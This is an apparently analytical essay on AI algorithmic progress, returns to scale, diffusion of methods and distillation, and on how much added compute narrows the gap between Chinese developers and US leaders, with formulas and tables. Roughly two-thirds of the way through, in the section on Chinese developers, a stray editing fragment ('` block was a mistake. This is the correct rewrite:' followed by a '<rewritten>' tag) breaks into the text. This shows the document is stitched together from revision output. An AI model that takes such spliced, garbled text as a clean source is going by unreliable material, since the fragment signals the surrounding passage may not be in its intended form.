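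Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts that the objection could be devastating to its estimate. The review for Epoch AI responds that different approaches all point to efficiency gains of several times a year. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Whitfill's criticism applies to nearly all estimates based on models that companies chose to build. The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 is less vulnerable, since both models come from the same developer and used similar amounts of compute. That comparison suggests efficiency gains of at least 2× a year.

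Another objection is that most of the progress called "algorithmic" comes from better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few purely algorithmic changes of recent years had a massive impact, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to synthetic text written by other models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 onward and found that data accounted for most of the improvement, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on model design mattered much less.

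Some evidence points to a smaller role for data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. The size of the effect probably depends on how capability is measured. The 2024 study measured the prediction of ordinary text, which data chosen to teach science or mathematics should improve less than it raises scores on those subjects.

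The dispute over data changes little in the months formula because A covers both data and methods, so G is the same whatever their mix. The mix matters more for whether a restricted developer can obtain the improvements, since a company can publish its model designs but keep its datasets private.

Post-training is a more serious gap, because developers publish so little about the compute it takes. Leaving out all or part of it can bias an estimate in either direction. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, so it missed any gains from better post-training. Those gains can be large. Ho's review estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Scher included the higher scores that post-training produces but generally left out the compute it used, which makes new models look too efficient. Scher believed post-training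 took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most of the models, in which case the error is small. For a model that used equal compute for both, the error would be a factor of two.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that the headline rates describe a single process at all. Byrnes, who claims no expertise in training language models, divides the improvements into five kinds:

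- Changes to the core learning algorithm. Beyond the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a correction to how developers balance model size against data, these have probably added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Techniques that let models handle much longer texts, which are important but hard to express as a gain in efficiency.
- Engineering that makes a particular set of chips run faster. This work never ends, but it has a ceiling, since no chip can exceed full use.
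- Better data, including text that stronger models generate.
- New abilities, such as handling images or reasoning at length, which don't simply make an old task cheaper.

On this account, the 2024 study's 3× estimate is largely an artifact of growing training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could trace gains of about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, most of them from two innovations that save more compute at larger scales. A developer that adopts such an innovation once and keeps enlarging its training runs will appear to make algorithmic progress every year, even if it invents nothing.

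Byrnes checks the breakdown against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 (2019) on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving might combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. The algorithms and data together account for 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. That is close to the rate for AlexNet and well below Ho's 10×, but it applies to a tiny model, and the split is a guess.

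The low figure of 30% a year conflicts less with the other estimates than it appears, because it covers only the first item on the list. The engineering item can be double counted, and Byrnes suspects that it was in the 2025 estimate of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. For example, if a company buys more chips and the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, the chips' useful output might fall from 60% of their peak to 40%. If its engineers then bring it back to 60%, they have made the cluster 1.5 times as productive. But if C already counts the operations that the chips actually perform, it includes that gain, so A should leave it out.

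## How returns to scale change the answer

In the reference case, tripling a state's compute gains it 5.1 months of frontier progress. The formula has no term for returns to scale, meaning how much capability rises when a developer multiplies its training compute and holds everything else fixed. It therefore gives the same figure whether the extra compute makes the state's models slightly better or far better. Leaving out returns to scale is correct under one condition, and when that condition fails, the answer can move by a month or more in either direction.

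### Why the slope cancels out

Suppose capability rises by β points whenever the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 1. Chips that multiply the state's effective compute by k then add β ln k points. The leaders gain β ln G points a year, so:

months bought = 12 × (β ln k) ÷ (β ln G) = 12 × ln k ÷ ln G

If β were half as large, the chips would add half as many points, but the leaders would also climb half as fast.

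The curve doesn't have to be straight either. If capability depends only on effective compute, the leaders reached the state's present level when they had as much effective compute as it has now, and its new level when they had k times that amount. The time between those dates depends on how fast their effective compute was growing. The shape of the curve determines only how much their models improved in that time.

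### When other progress does not act like extra compute

The cancellation works because the formula treats every improvement as a multiplier on compute. Some improvements may instead add a fixed amount of capability. A new set of practice tasks, for example, might raise a model's score by three points whatever the size of the training run. To allow for this, write:

capability = β ln C + γt

C is physical compute, t is time in years, and γ is the number of points that the leaders gain each year from everything except compute. If physical compute grows by a factor of g_C a year, then:

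months bought = 12 × β ln k ÷ (β ln g_C + γ)

With g_C at 4.5, setting β to 1 and γ to ln 3, or 1.10, reproduces the reference case. Tripling the compute then gains the state 12 × 1.10 ÷ (1.50 + 1.10), or 5.1 months. If β falls to 0.5 and γ stays the same, the gain is 12 × 0.55 ÷ (0.75 + 1.10), or 3.6 months. The gain shrinks because the chips have half the effect while the leaders' other progress continues at the same rate.

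Halving β gives the same answer as raising the growth of algorithmic efficiency from 3× to 9× a year. A high rate taken from a flat curve, such as the 20× from Llama 3.1, already accounts for weak returns to scale, so an analyst who uses it for G and also lowers β would count them twice.

Ho and colleagues estimated both terms on their capability scale. β averaged 0.168 across the three Llama families, and γ was 0.297 points a year. If compute grows 4.5× a year, these values imply progress of 0.55 points a year, which matches the rate they observed at the frontier. Tripling a state's compute would then gain it 4.0 months. If the frontier rate is held at 0.55, Llama 2's β of 0.20 gives 4.8 months and Llama 3.1's β of 0.12 gives 2.9. Each family's β was estimated from only four models, and Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether β changes with scale.

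### Methods that work better at larger scale

A scale-dependent innovation is a method that improves efficiency more when training uses more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out how much past progress came from such methods.

The experiments began with a small modern Transformer and replaced newer components with older ones. Most of the changes made little difference. Restoring four older components together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3, although multiplying their separate effects gave a factor of 3.4.

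They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design for language models, at sizes up to a few tens of millions of parameters. For each design, they fitted a curve relating compute to the error in predicting text. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gap widened because the Transformer makes better use of additional compute. In the revised version, multiplying compute by ten removes 19% of the Transformer's avoidable error, compared with 14% of the LSTM's.

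The first version extended these curves to about 10²³ FLOP, the scale of large training runs in its data for 2025, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. Two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 91% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, reports that the gain would be 155× if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

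The extrapolation is the weak point. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. The curves therefore extend at least five orders of magnitude past the data, and small errors in slope greatly change the result. In the revised version of the paper, the estimated gain by 2023 is 3,360×, down from 6,930×. The figure would be 485× if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and 35,860× if it were 25% larger. Gundlach and colleagues also found little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, and accept that better tuning might narrow the gap.

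Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested newer methods on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only with more compute. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Their measure of efficiency compares how many steps a model needs to reach a given error with and without the method. A value above 1 means that the method saves compute:

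| Method | What it changes | 50 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored information to save memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Looks back at only some of the earlier text | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encodes how far apart words are | 1.87 | 1.35 |

Sanderson and colleagues class the two attention methods as compute-dependent because they hurt performance in the small model and made little difference in the larger one. But the experiment doesn't show them becoming useful, and it covers only a doubling in model size. The numbers are also inconsistent, since both methods finished the larger run with a lower error than the baseline, which by the study's own definition should put them above 1. The supposedly compute-independent methods also lost much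 of their advantage in the larger model. So the table is better evidence that a method's value changes with scale than that methods fall neatly into two groups.

### What this means for a developer short of chips

More compute can make a previously useless method worth adopting. Suppose a developer triples its chips and can now use a technique that cuts the compute it needs by a third. Its effective compute rises 4.5-fold instead of threefold. If the leaders adopted the technique long ago and get nothing further from it, the chips provide 6.9 months of frontier progress instead of 5.1.

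Scale-dependent methods also matter for a developer that already uses them, because they affect how an analyst should measure the leaders' progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers. The models appear to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but show no annual gain when compared with a standard Transformer, because their advantage over it stays at twofold.

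Chinese developers already use Transformers, so the Transformer is the sensible baseline, and k is the increase in their compute. The analyst then has to measure the leaders against the same baseline. If part of the reference case's threefold annual gain came from the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs growing with scale, the growth in compute already accounts for that part, and A should exclude it. If that part is half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency grows only 1.7× a year, G falls from 13.5 to 7.8, and tripling the compute adds 6.4 months of progress. If larger training runs explained the entire threefold gain, tripling the compute would add 8.8 months.

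The 8.8-month figure is hard to defend. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a Transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute almost as fast as a modern one, so the later changes they tested did little to increase the gains from added compute. Larger training runs also can't explain how DeepSeek-V3 outscored the original GPT-4 with far less compute. Ho adds that models improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute.

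Progress has also been fast at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5× a year, although Byrnes attributes part of a similar saving to faster chips. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that favor large training runs because they were scaling up at the time. If so, a developer that expects to remain short of chips might look for and find different methods.

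A smaller upward adjustment is more plausible. The best candidate for a newer scale-dependent method is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed it doubles efficiency at any scale. Forethought cites two studies with larger estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the advantage grows with compute. The studies' results differ too much to give a reliable estimate of how fast it grows.

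The gains from better data may instead shrink with scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, better datasets improved efficiency 12-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. If a developer's data methods cut the compute it needed by a factor of three before an influx of chips but only by a factor of two afterward, tripling its compute would only double its effective compute. The chips would then buy 3.2 months of progress.

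### Diminishing returns and the value of a month

Returns to compute could fall if developers run out of useful text. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same collection of web pages, and a developer that selects strictly has to train on the same text many times. Text written by models may relieve the shortage, but Patel and Han did not test that. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limits on data would slow but not stop very rapid AI progress.

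A shortage of text would probably affect the leaders first, since they have the most compute to use on it. If β halved for them but not for the restricted state, tripling the state's compute would be worth 7.1 months at the leaders' new, slower pace, but only if the state were close behind them. For a state further back, a tripling would still cut the lag by 5.1 months, because the state would be reaching levels that the leaders had passed before their returns fell.

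Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a broader argument about diminishing returns. They compare a leader whose spending on compute grows 3.6× a year with a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4× a year, and from better algorithms, which improve 2.8×. The model's prediction error depends on effective compute E like this:

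error = 1.7 + 1070 × E^(−0.155)

The error can approach 1.7 but never fall below it. The leader moves ahead at first, but its room to improve shrinks while the meek developer keeps improving. With these numbers, the gap peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was enough for a leading model. With an older estimate of the scaling curve, it peaks after about ten years.

This does not reduce the months that chips buy, because in the model, error depends only on effective compute. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, so tripling the meek developer's compute buys 5.0 months whether it happens in year one or year twenty. The lag grows as the gap in error closes. After ten years, the gap in error is less than half its peak, but the meek developer is nearly five years behind and falling almost six months further behind every year. Each month of lag represents a smaller difference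 in quality as the gap in error closes.

The evidence for convergence is mixed. *Meek Models* found that cheap-to-run models had nearly caught up with the best on MMLU-Pro. But when it compared models by parameter count, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. The argument for convergence also applies most directly to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether it holds for models that train on their own output or learn by reinforcement learning, whose returns may follow a different curve.

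Whether the gap closes also depends on how one measures it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly. It may persist or widen on a measure with no maximum, such as the capability index. The index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so a leader whose compute keeps growing faster would keep extending its lead.

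The same improvement can look small on one measure and large on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that fails 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% raises the success rate per step by only half a percentage point, but it doubles the length of task the model can manage to 138 steps. On the standard scaling curve that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, so an ordinary chip shipment would achieve only part of that reduction.

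Thresholds can make a small gain in capability important too. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon may already enable most of the possible harm, and further improvement may add little. For a capability like this, Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls on compute delay a restricted developer but don't stop it, as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving. The months bought then measure how much earlier the danger would arrive. In a contest between two attackers, or between an attacker and a defender, there may be no level beyond which improvement adds little, because even a slight advantage can decide the outcome. For example, any phone can now beat the world chess champion, but a stronger chess program still beats a weaker one.

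The table below shows the effect of changing returns to scale, β, by a factor of two for both the leaders and the restricted state. Progress from other sources, γ, stays at its reference value. Halving β cuts the months bought by about 30%, and doubling it adds about 27%. The bottom row also covers the case in which larger training runs account for half of the measured algorithmic progress.

| Returns to scale | k = 1.25 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
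|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (β halved) | 0.7 months | 2.2 months | 3.6 months | 5.2 months |
| Constant (reference case) | 1.0 months | 3.2 months | 5.1 months | 7.4 months |
| Rising (β doubled) | 1.3 months | 4.1 months | 6.4 months | 9.4 months |

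## How quickly algorithms reach the restricted developers

The developer receiving the chips may have methods as good as the leaders' or a year out of date. The age of those methods affects how far behind the leaders the developer remains afterward, but not how many months of progress the chips add.

### Adding a diffusion lag to the model

Let d be the diffusion lag, the time in years between a leading developer's use of an algorithmic advance and the restricted developer's use of it. If the leaders' algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g_A each year, methods that are d years old are less efficient by a factor of g_A^d. With C_L for the leader's compute and C_T for the trailing developer's, the leader has (C_L ÷ C_T) × g_A^d times as much effective compute. The time the frontier takes to grow by that factor is the gap:

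gap in years = [ln(C_L ÷ C_T) + d × ln g_A] ÷ ln G

A compute ratio of ten is a realistic example. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put US capacity at roughly ten times China's. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At that ratio, the reference case gives:

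| Diffusion lag | Gap | Months bought by tripling compute | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 months | 5.1 | 48% |
| Six months | 13.1 months | 5.1 | 39% |
| One year | 15.7 months | 5.1 | 32% |

The chips add 5.1 months of progress in every row, which closes nearly half of the gap for a developer with current methods but less than a third for one whose methods are a year old.

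Each month of diffusion lag adds about 0.4 months to the gap, because the lag sets a developer back by the leaders' progress in algorithms but not by their growth in chips. A one-year lag therefore adds 5.1 months, and a developer that far behind would gain as much from suddenly obtaining the leaders' current methods as from tripling its compute. The lag matters more if algorithms improve faster. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, a one-year lag widens the gap from 7.3 to 14.5 months, while tripling compute narrows it by only 3.5 months.

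The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap, meaning how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier, which also depends on how fast the follower's own compute and methods improve.

### How methods spread

Some methods spread through published papers. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek-V3 came out. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes the model's memory-saving attention design as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot also trained Kimi K2 with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's connections during training. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon had substantially outperformed the usual algorithm at the same compute. Researchers outside both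 companies introduced Muon in 2024, but DeepSeek first used it in a flagship model in April 2026, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Even a free, published improvement can take more than a year to reach a leading model, partly because a developer usually changes its basic design and training methods only when it trains a new generation of models.

Open-weight models spread methods faster, because anyone who downloads one can inspect its design and build on it. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese and US developers adopted the major open model families at similar rates immediately after release. But the weights don't include the training data, which may account for most of the gains, and the leading US companies keep the weights of their best models private. Open-weight models also carry methods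 and data to the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for one of its models.

Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished methods with them. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread between leading companies. Such moves probably help Chinese developers less than US ones. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for purchasing power, and Epoch AI notes that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to US institutions stay there.

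Releasing a product also reveals information, if only that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structure, in seven months from little more than a high-level description. Its version scored 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Epoch AI repeats a rumor that Anthropic reproduced the method behind o1 within about two weeks of the announcement.

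These intervals understate d, which is measured from when the leader begins using a method. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before it announced the model. Even a follower that understands a new pretraining method at once still has to train a model with it, which might take three months. A three-month delay alone adds 1.3 months to the gap.

Theft is the channel with the least public evidence. In Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that spies hardly needed an operation to learn the companies' secrets, since they could go to a party in San Francisco. He expected that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. In the reference case, a secret that improved efficiency tenfold would advance a developer that stole it by 10.6 months, as much as ten times the chips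 would. Someone who stole a finished model's parameters would not need to train the model, so the formula would not apply.

### What secrecy does to the lag

OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues note that it published almost none of this for GPT-4 four years later. Such secrecy keeps followers from learning through published papers, so they have to depend on other channels. If secrecy lengthened the diffusion lag from six months to a year, the gap in the reference case would grow by 2.5 months, which is half the amount that tripling the compute would reduce it. Companies could slow followers further by withholding their best models from the public, since followers would then have less to learn from.

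Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and US companies can adopt them while keeping their own private. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were easy and complete.

A single value of d averages over methods that may spread at very different speeds. Mertens and colleagues found that techniques specific to individual developers contributed about as much as progress common to all of them to reducing the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score. Suppose half of the leaders' progress, on a logarithmic scale, spreads immediately and the other half takes two years. The average lag is then one year, and the gap is 15.7 months, the same as if every method took a year.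 But a researcher who looked only at published methods would conclude that d was zero.

### When an efficiency gain helps followers and when it helps leaders

Better algorithms make old capabilities cheaper (the access effect) and new ones possible (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with image recognition, where training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs like this fall, smaller companies and eventually individuals can afford capabilities that once only the largest companies could.

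A restricted developer can gain access to new capabilities while falling further behind the leader. In the reference case, the developer in the earlier example, with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips, takes 25 months to match the model the leader had at the start. By then, the leader has about 230 times as much effective compute as it did at the start, and the gap has grown from 10.6 months to 25.

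The results from Mertens and colleagues allow a comparison of the two effects on real models. The compute that major developers needed for the modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, which is a large access effect. The fall is about 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included.

The effect on performance was smaller. The top score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the regression, shared algorithmic progress alone would have raised Llama 2's score to about 47%, while the increase in training compute alone would have raised it to about 89%. The second figure is higher than GPT-4.5's actual score because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute.

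Which effect matters more therefore depends on the capability. Better algorithms can get a state much of the way to something the leaders achieved years ago, but staying close to the frontier also takes compute.

The exception is a task with a maximum score that the leaders have nearly reached. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, which programs have recognized with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A practical ceiling can have the same effect. An app that has to recognize a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also recognizes rare words.

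### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

The best-known case for a Chinese lead is DeepSeek-V3. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 modified to comply with US export rules. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many.

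Timing explains some of that difference. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after the Llama model, and five months of progress at the reference rate would account for a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of seven. Chip-hours are also a crude unit, because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in a less precise format, which lets a chip perform more operations per hour.

A larger problem is the choice of Llama as the comparison. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every piece of text, whereas DeepSeek-V3 uses a small fraction. Meta published its figures, but it wasn't necessarily the most efficient US developer. The regressions by Mertens and colleagues allow a wider comparison. The table converts their estimates into efficiency relative to DeepSeek, so a value of 2 means that a developer needed half as much compute for the same MMLU-Pro score:

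| Developer | All 809 models | Large models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Meta | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Google | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 5.9 | 7.0 |

Among large models, DeepSeek is about seven times as efficient as Meta, much as the chip-hours suggest, but only about as efficient as Google and less efficient than OpenAI and Anthropic. When small models are included, even Meta is ahead of DeepSeek. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside guesses about training compute and are too uncertain to establish that either company leads. The result for xAI is a reason to doubt those guesses, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Still, the table shows that DeepSeek's advantage over Meta can't be taken as an advantage over US developers in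 general.

### What DeepSeek's costs include

DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It covers the final run and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. Comparing it with a US company's whole research budget would make DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. In the formula, C_L and C_T have to either both measure final training runs or both measure total compute.

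In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of training on the outputs of US models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). The agencies claimed that this had let DeepSeek understate its cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. If the accusations are right, DeepSeek's final run may still have taken 2.788 million GPU-hours, but part of its apparent efficiency came from compute that US companies had paid for.

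Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mentions smuggled chips, alongside distillation, as a possible source of Chinese progress. Smuggled chips don't change a count of operations based on a model's size and training data. But when an analyst infers a developer's compute from the chips it is known to have, undercounting those chips makes the developer look more efficient than it is.

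### The evidence from 2026

According to DeepSeek's report on V4, the largest version uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly three times the compute used for V3, but about half of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4. The V4 figure excludes post-training.

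*DeepSeek-V4* places its model three to six months behind the leaders on reasoning tests. If the leaders had ten times DeepSeek's compute, the formula would imply that DeepSeek's methods were 11 to 18 months ahead of theirs. It seems more likely that the leaders' training runs were less than ten times as large, that DeepSeek benefited from distillation, or that the tests overstate its model's ability.

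V4's most impressive efficiency gains are in running the model. With a million tokens of text, it needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory for stored context. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire takes this as a sign that Chinese developers are largely keeping pace with efficiency gains at US companies. The gains are good evidence of engineering skill, but a model that takes less compute to run on long texts doesn't necessarily take less compute to train.

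Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the argument that a shortage of chips makes developers inventive. Fortune reports that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that the company couldn't simply scale up compute and had to focus on research and efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that research across China also shifted toward compute efficiency after the 2022 export controls. Days before K3's release, SemiAnalysis had said that Chinese developers had too little compute to truly reach the frontier. According to The Decoder, early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below the best US models, and Moonshot agrees that it trails them. K3 came closer to the frontier than many people expected, but it didn't disprove SemiAnalysis's claim.

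K3 also combined efficiency gains with more compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that new designs and better training and data recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. That is slightly below the threefold annual gain in the reference case. K3 also uses 104 billion parameters for each token, up from 32 billion in K2, so training it on the same amount of text would have taken over three times the compute. Together, the two changes multiply effective compute by at least eight, compared with 13.5 for the frontier in the reference case. If Moonshot also used about 1.7 times as much text, it matched the frontier's pace.

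` block was a mistake. This is the correct rewrite:

<rewritten>
The chip shortage gives Chinese developers a reason to look for more efficient algorithms, but US companies have more compute for finding them. Epoch AI points out that testing whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and that Google and OpenAI developed the Transformer and reasoning models. Josephson likewise argues that the largest algorithmic gains have required large-scale compute to discover and verify.

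The evidence suggests that the strongest Chinese developers are roughly level with US companies in methods outsiders can see and somewhat behind in those they can't. A reasonable working range for their diffusion lag is therefore zero to six months, though the lag could be longer if US companies' unpublished advances are large. If the lag is in that range and these developers have a tenth of the compute, tripling their compute would close 39% to 48% of the gap the model predicts.

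## Training on a leading model's outputs as a substitute for compute

A restricted developer can train on the outputs of leading models even without access to the methods used to build them. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University gives the example of Google, which distills its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The practice is disputed when developers train competing products on a rival's outputs.

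### What the student learns from

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match those probabilities. If a text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, ordinary training teaches the student only that "Canberra" came next. A teacher might give 90% to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana", which also tells the student which wrong answers are nearly right. For each token, the student minimizes:

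loss = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

The sum runs over all possible tokens v, where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but with p equal to 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all others.

A rival usually can't do this with a closed model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explains that companies selling access to their models don't expose the necessary information. The rival has to train on text instead, most simply a set of finished answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used those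 to further train an Alibaba model.

A student model can learn more from reasoning traces than from answers alone, because the traces include the steps that lead to an answer. Agent transcripts record what a model did during a longer task, such as which files it opened and which tests it ran. A teacher model can also write practice problems or grade the student model's work.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. But the developer again needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher has to be one of the developer's own models or an open-weight one.

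Distillation can save compute because the student model learns from a teacher's solutions instead of discovering good behavior by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may need hundreds of attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds, and the reward often shows only whether the whole attempt was right. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) notes that generating these attempts takes up most of the compute in post-training.

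### How much compute it saves

The classic example of this approach is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. But BERT's weights were public, so DistilBERT's developers could train it to match BERT's full output probabilities and reuse some of BERT's layers.

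The saving also leaves out the cost of the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the total into three parts. With the usual approximation for the cost of running a model, it is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens on which they train. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second to run the teacher, and the third to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens of the teacher's output. The three terms are then 6 × 10²², 2 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A follower that buys the text from the leader uses its own chips only to train the student, which takes about 1% of the total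 compute.

Busbridge and colleagues tested student and teacher models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already existed and the compute used to train the student was below a threshold, which rose with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training did at least as well. A better teacher didn't always help, because a weak student had trouble imitating a teacher that was too far ahead of it.

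Those experiments measured how well models predict text. For reasoning, the most favorable measurement is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), where small models first trained on answers from larger ones and then went through on-policy distillation. In Alibaba's own comparison, the on-policy stage took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and produced a higher score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition (74.4% against 67.6%).

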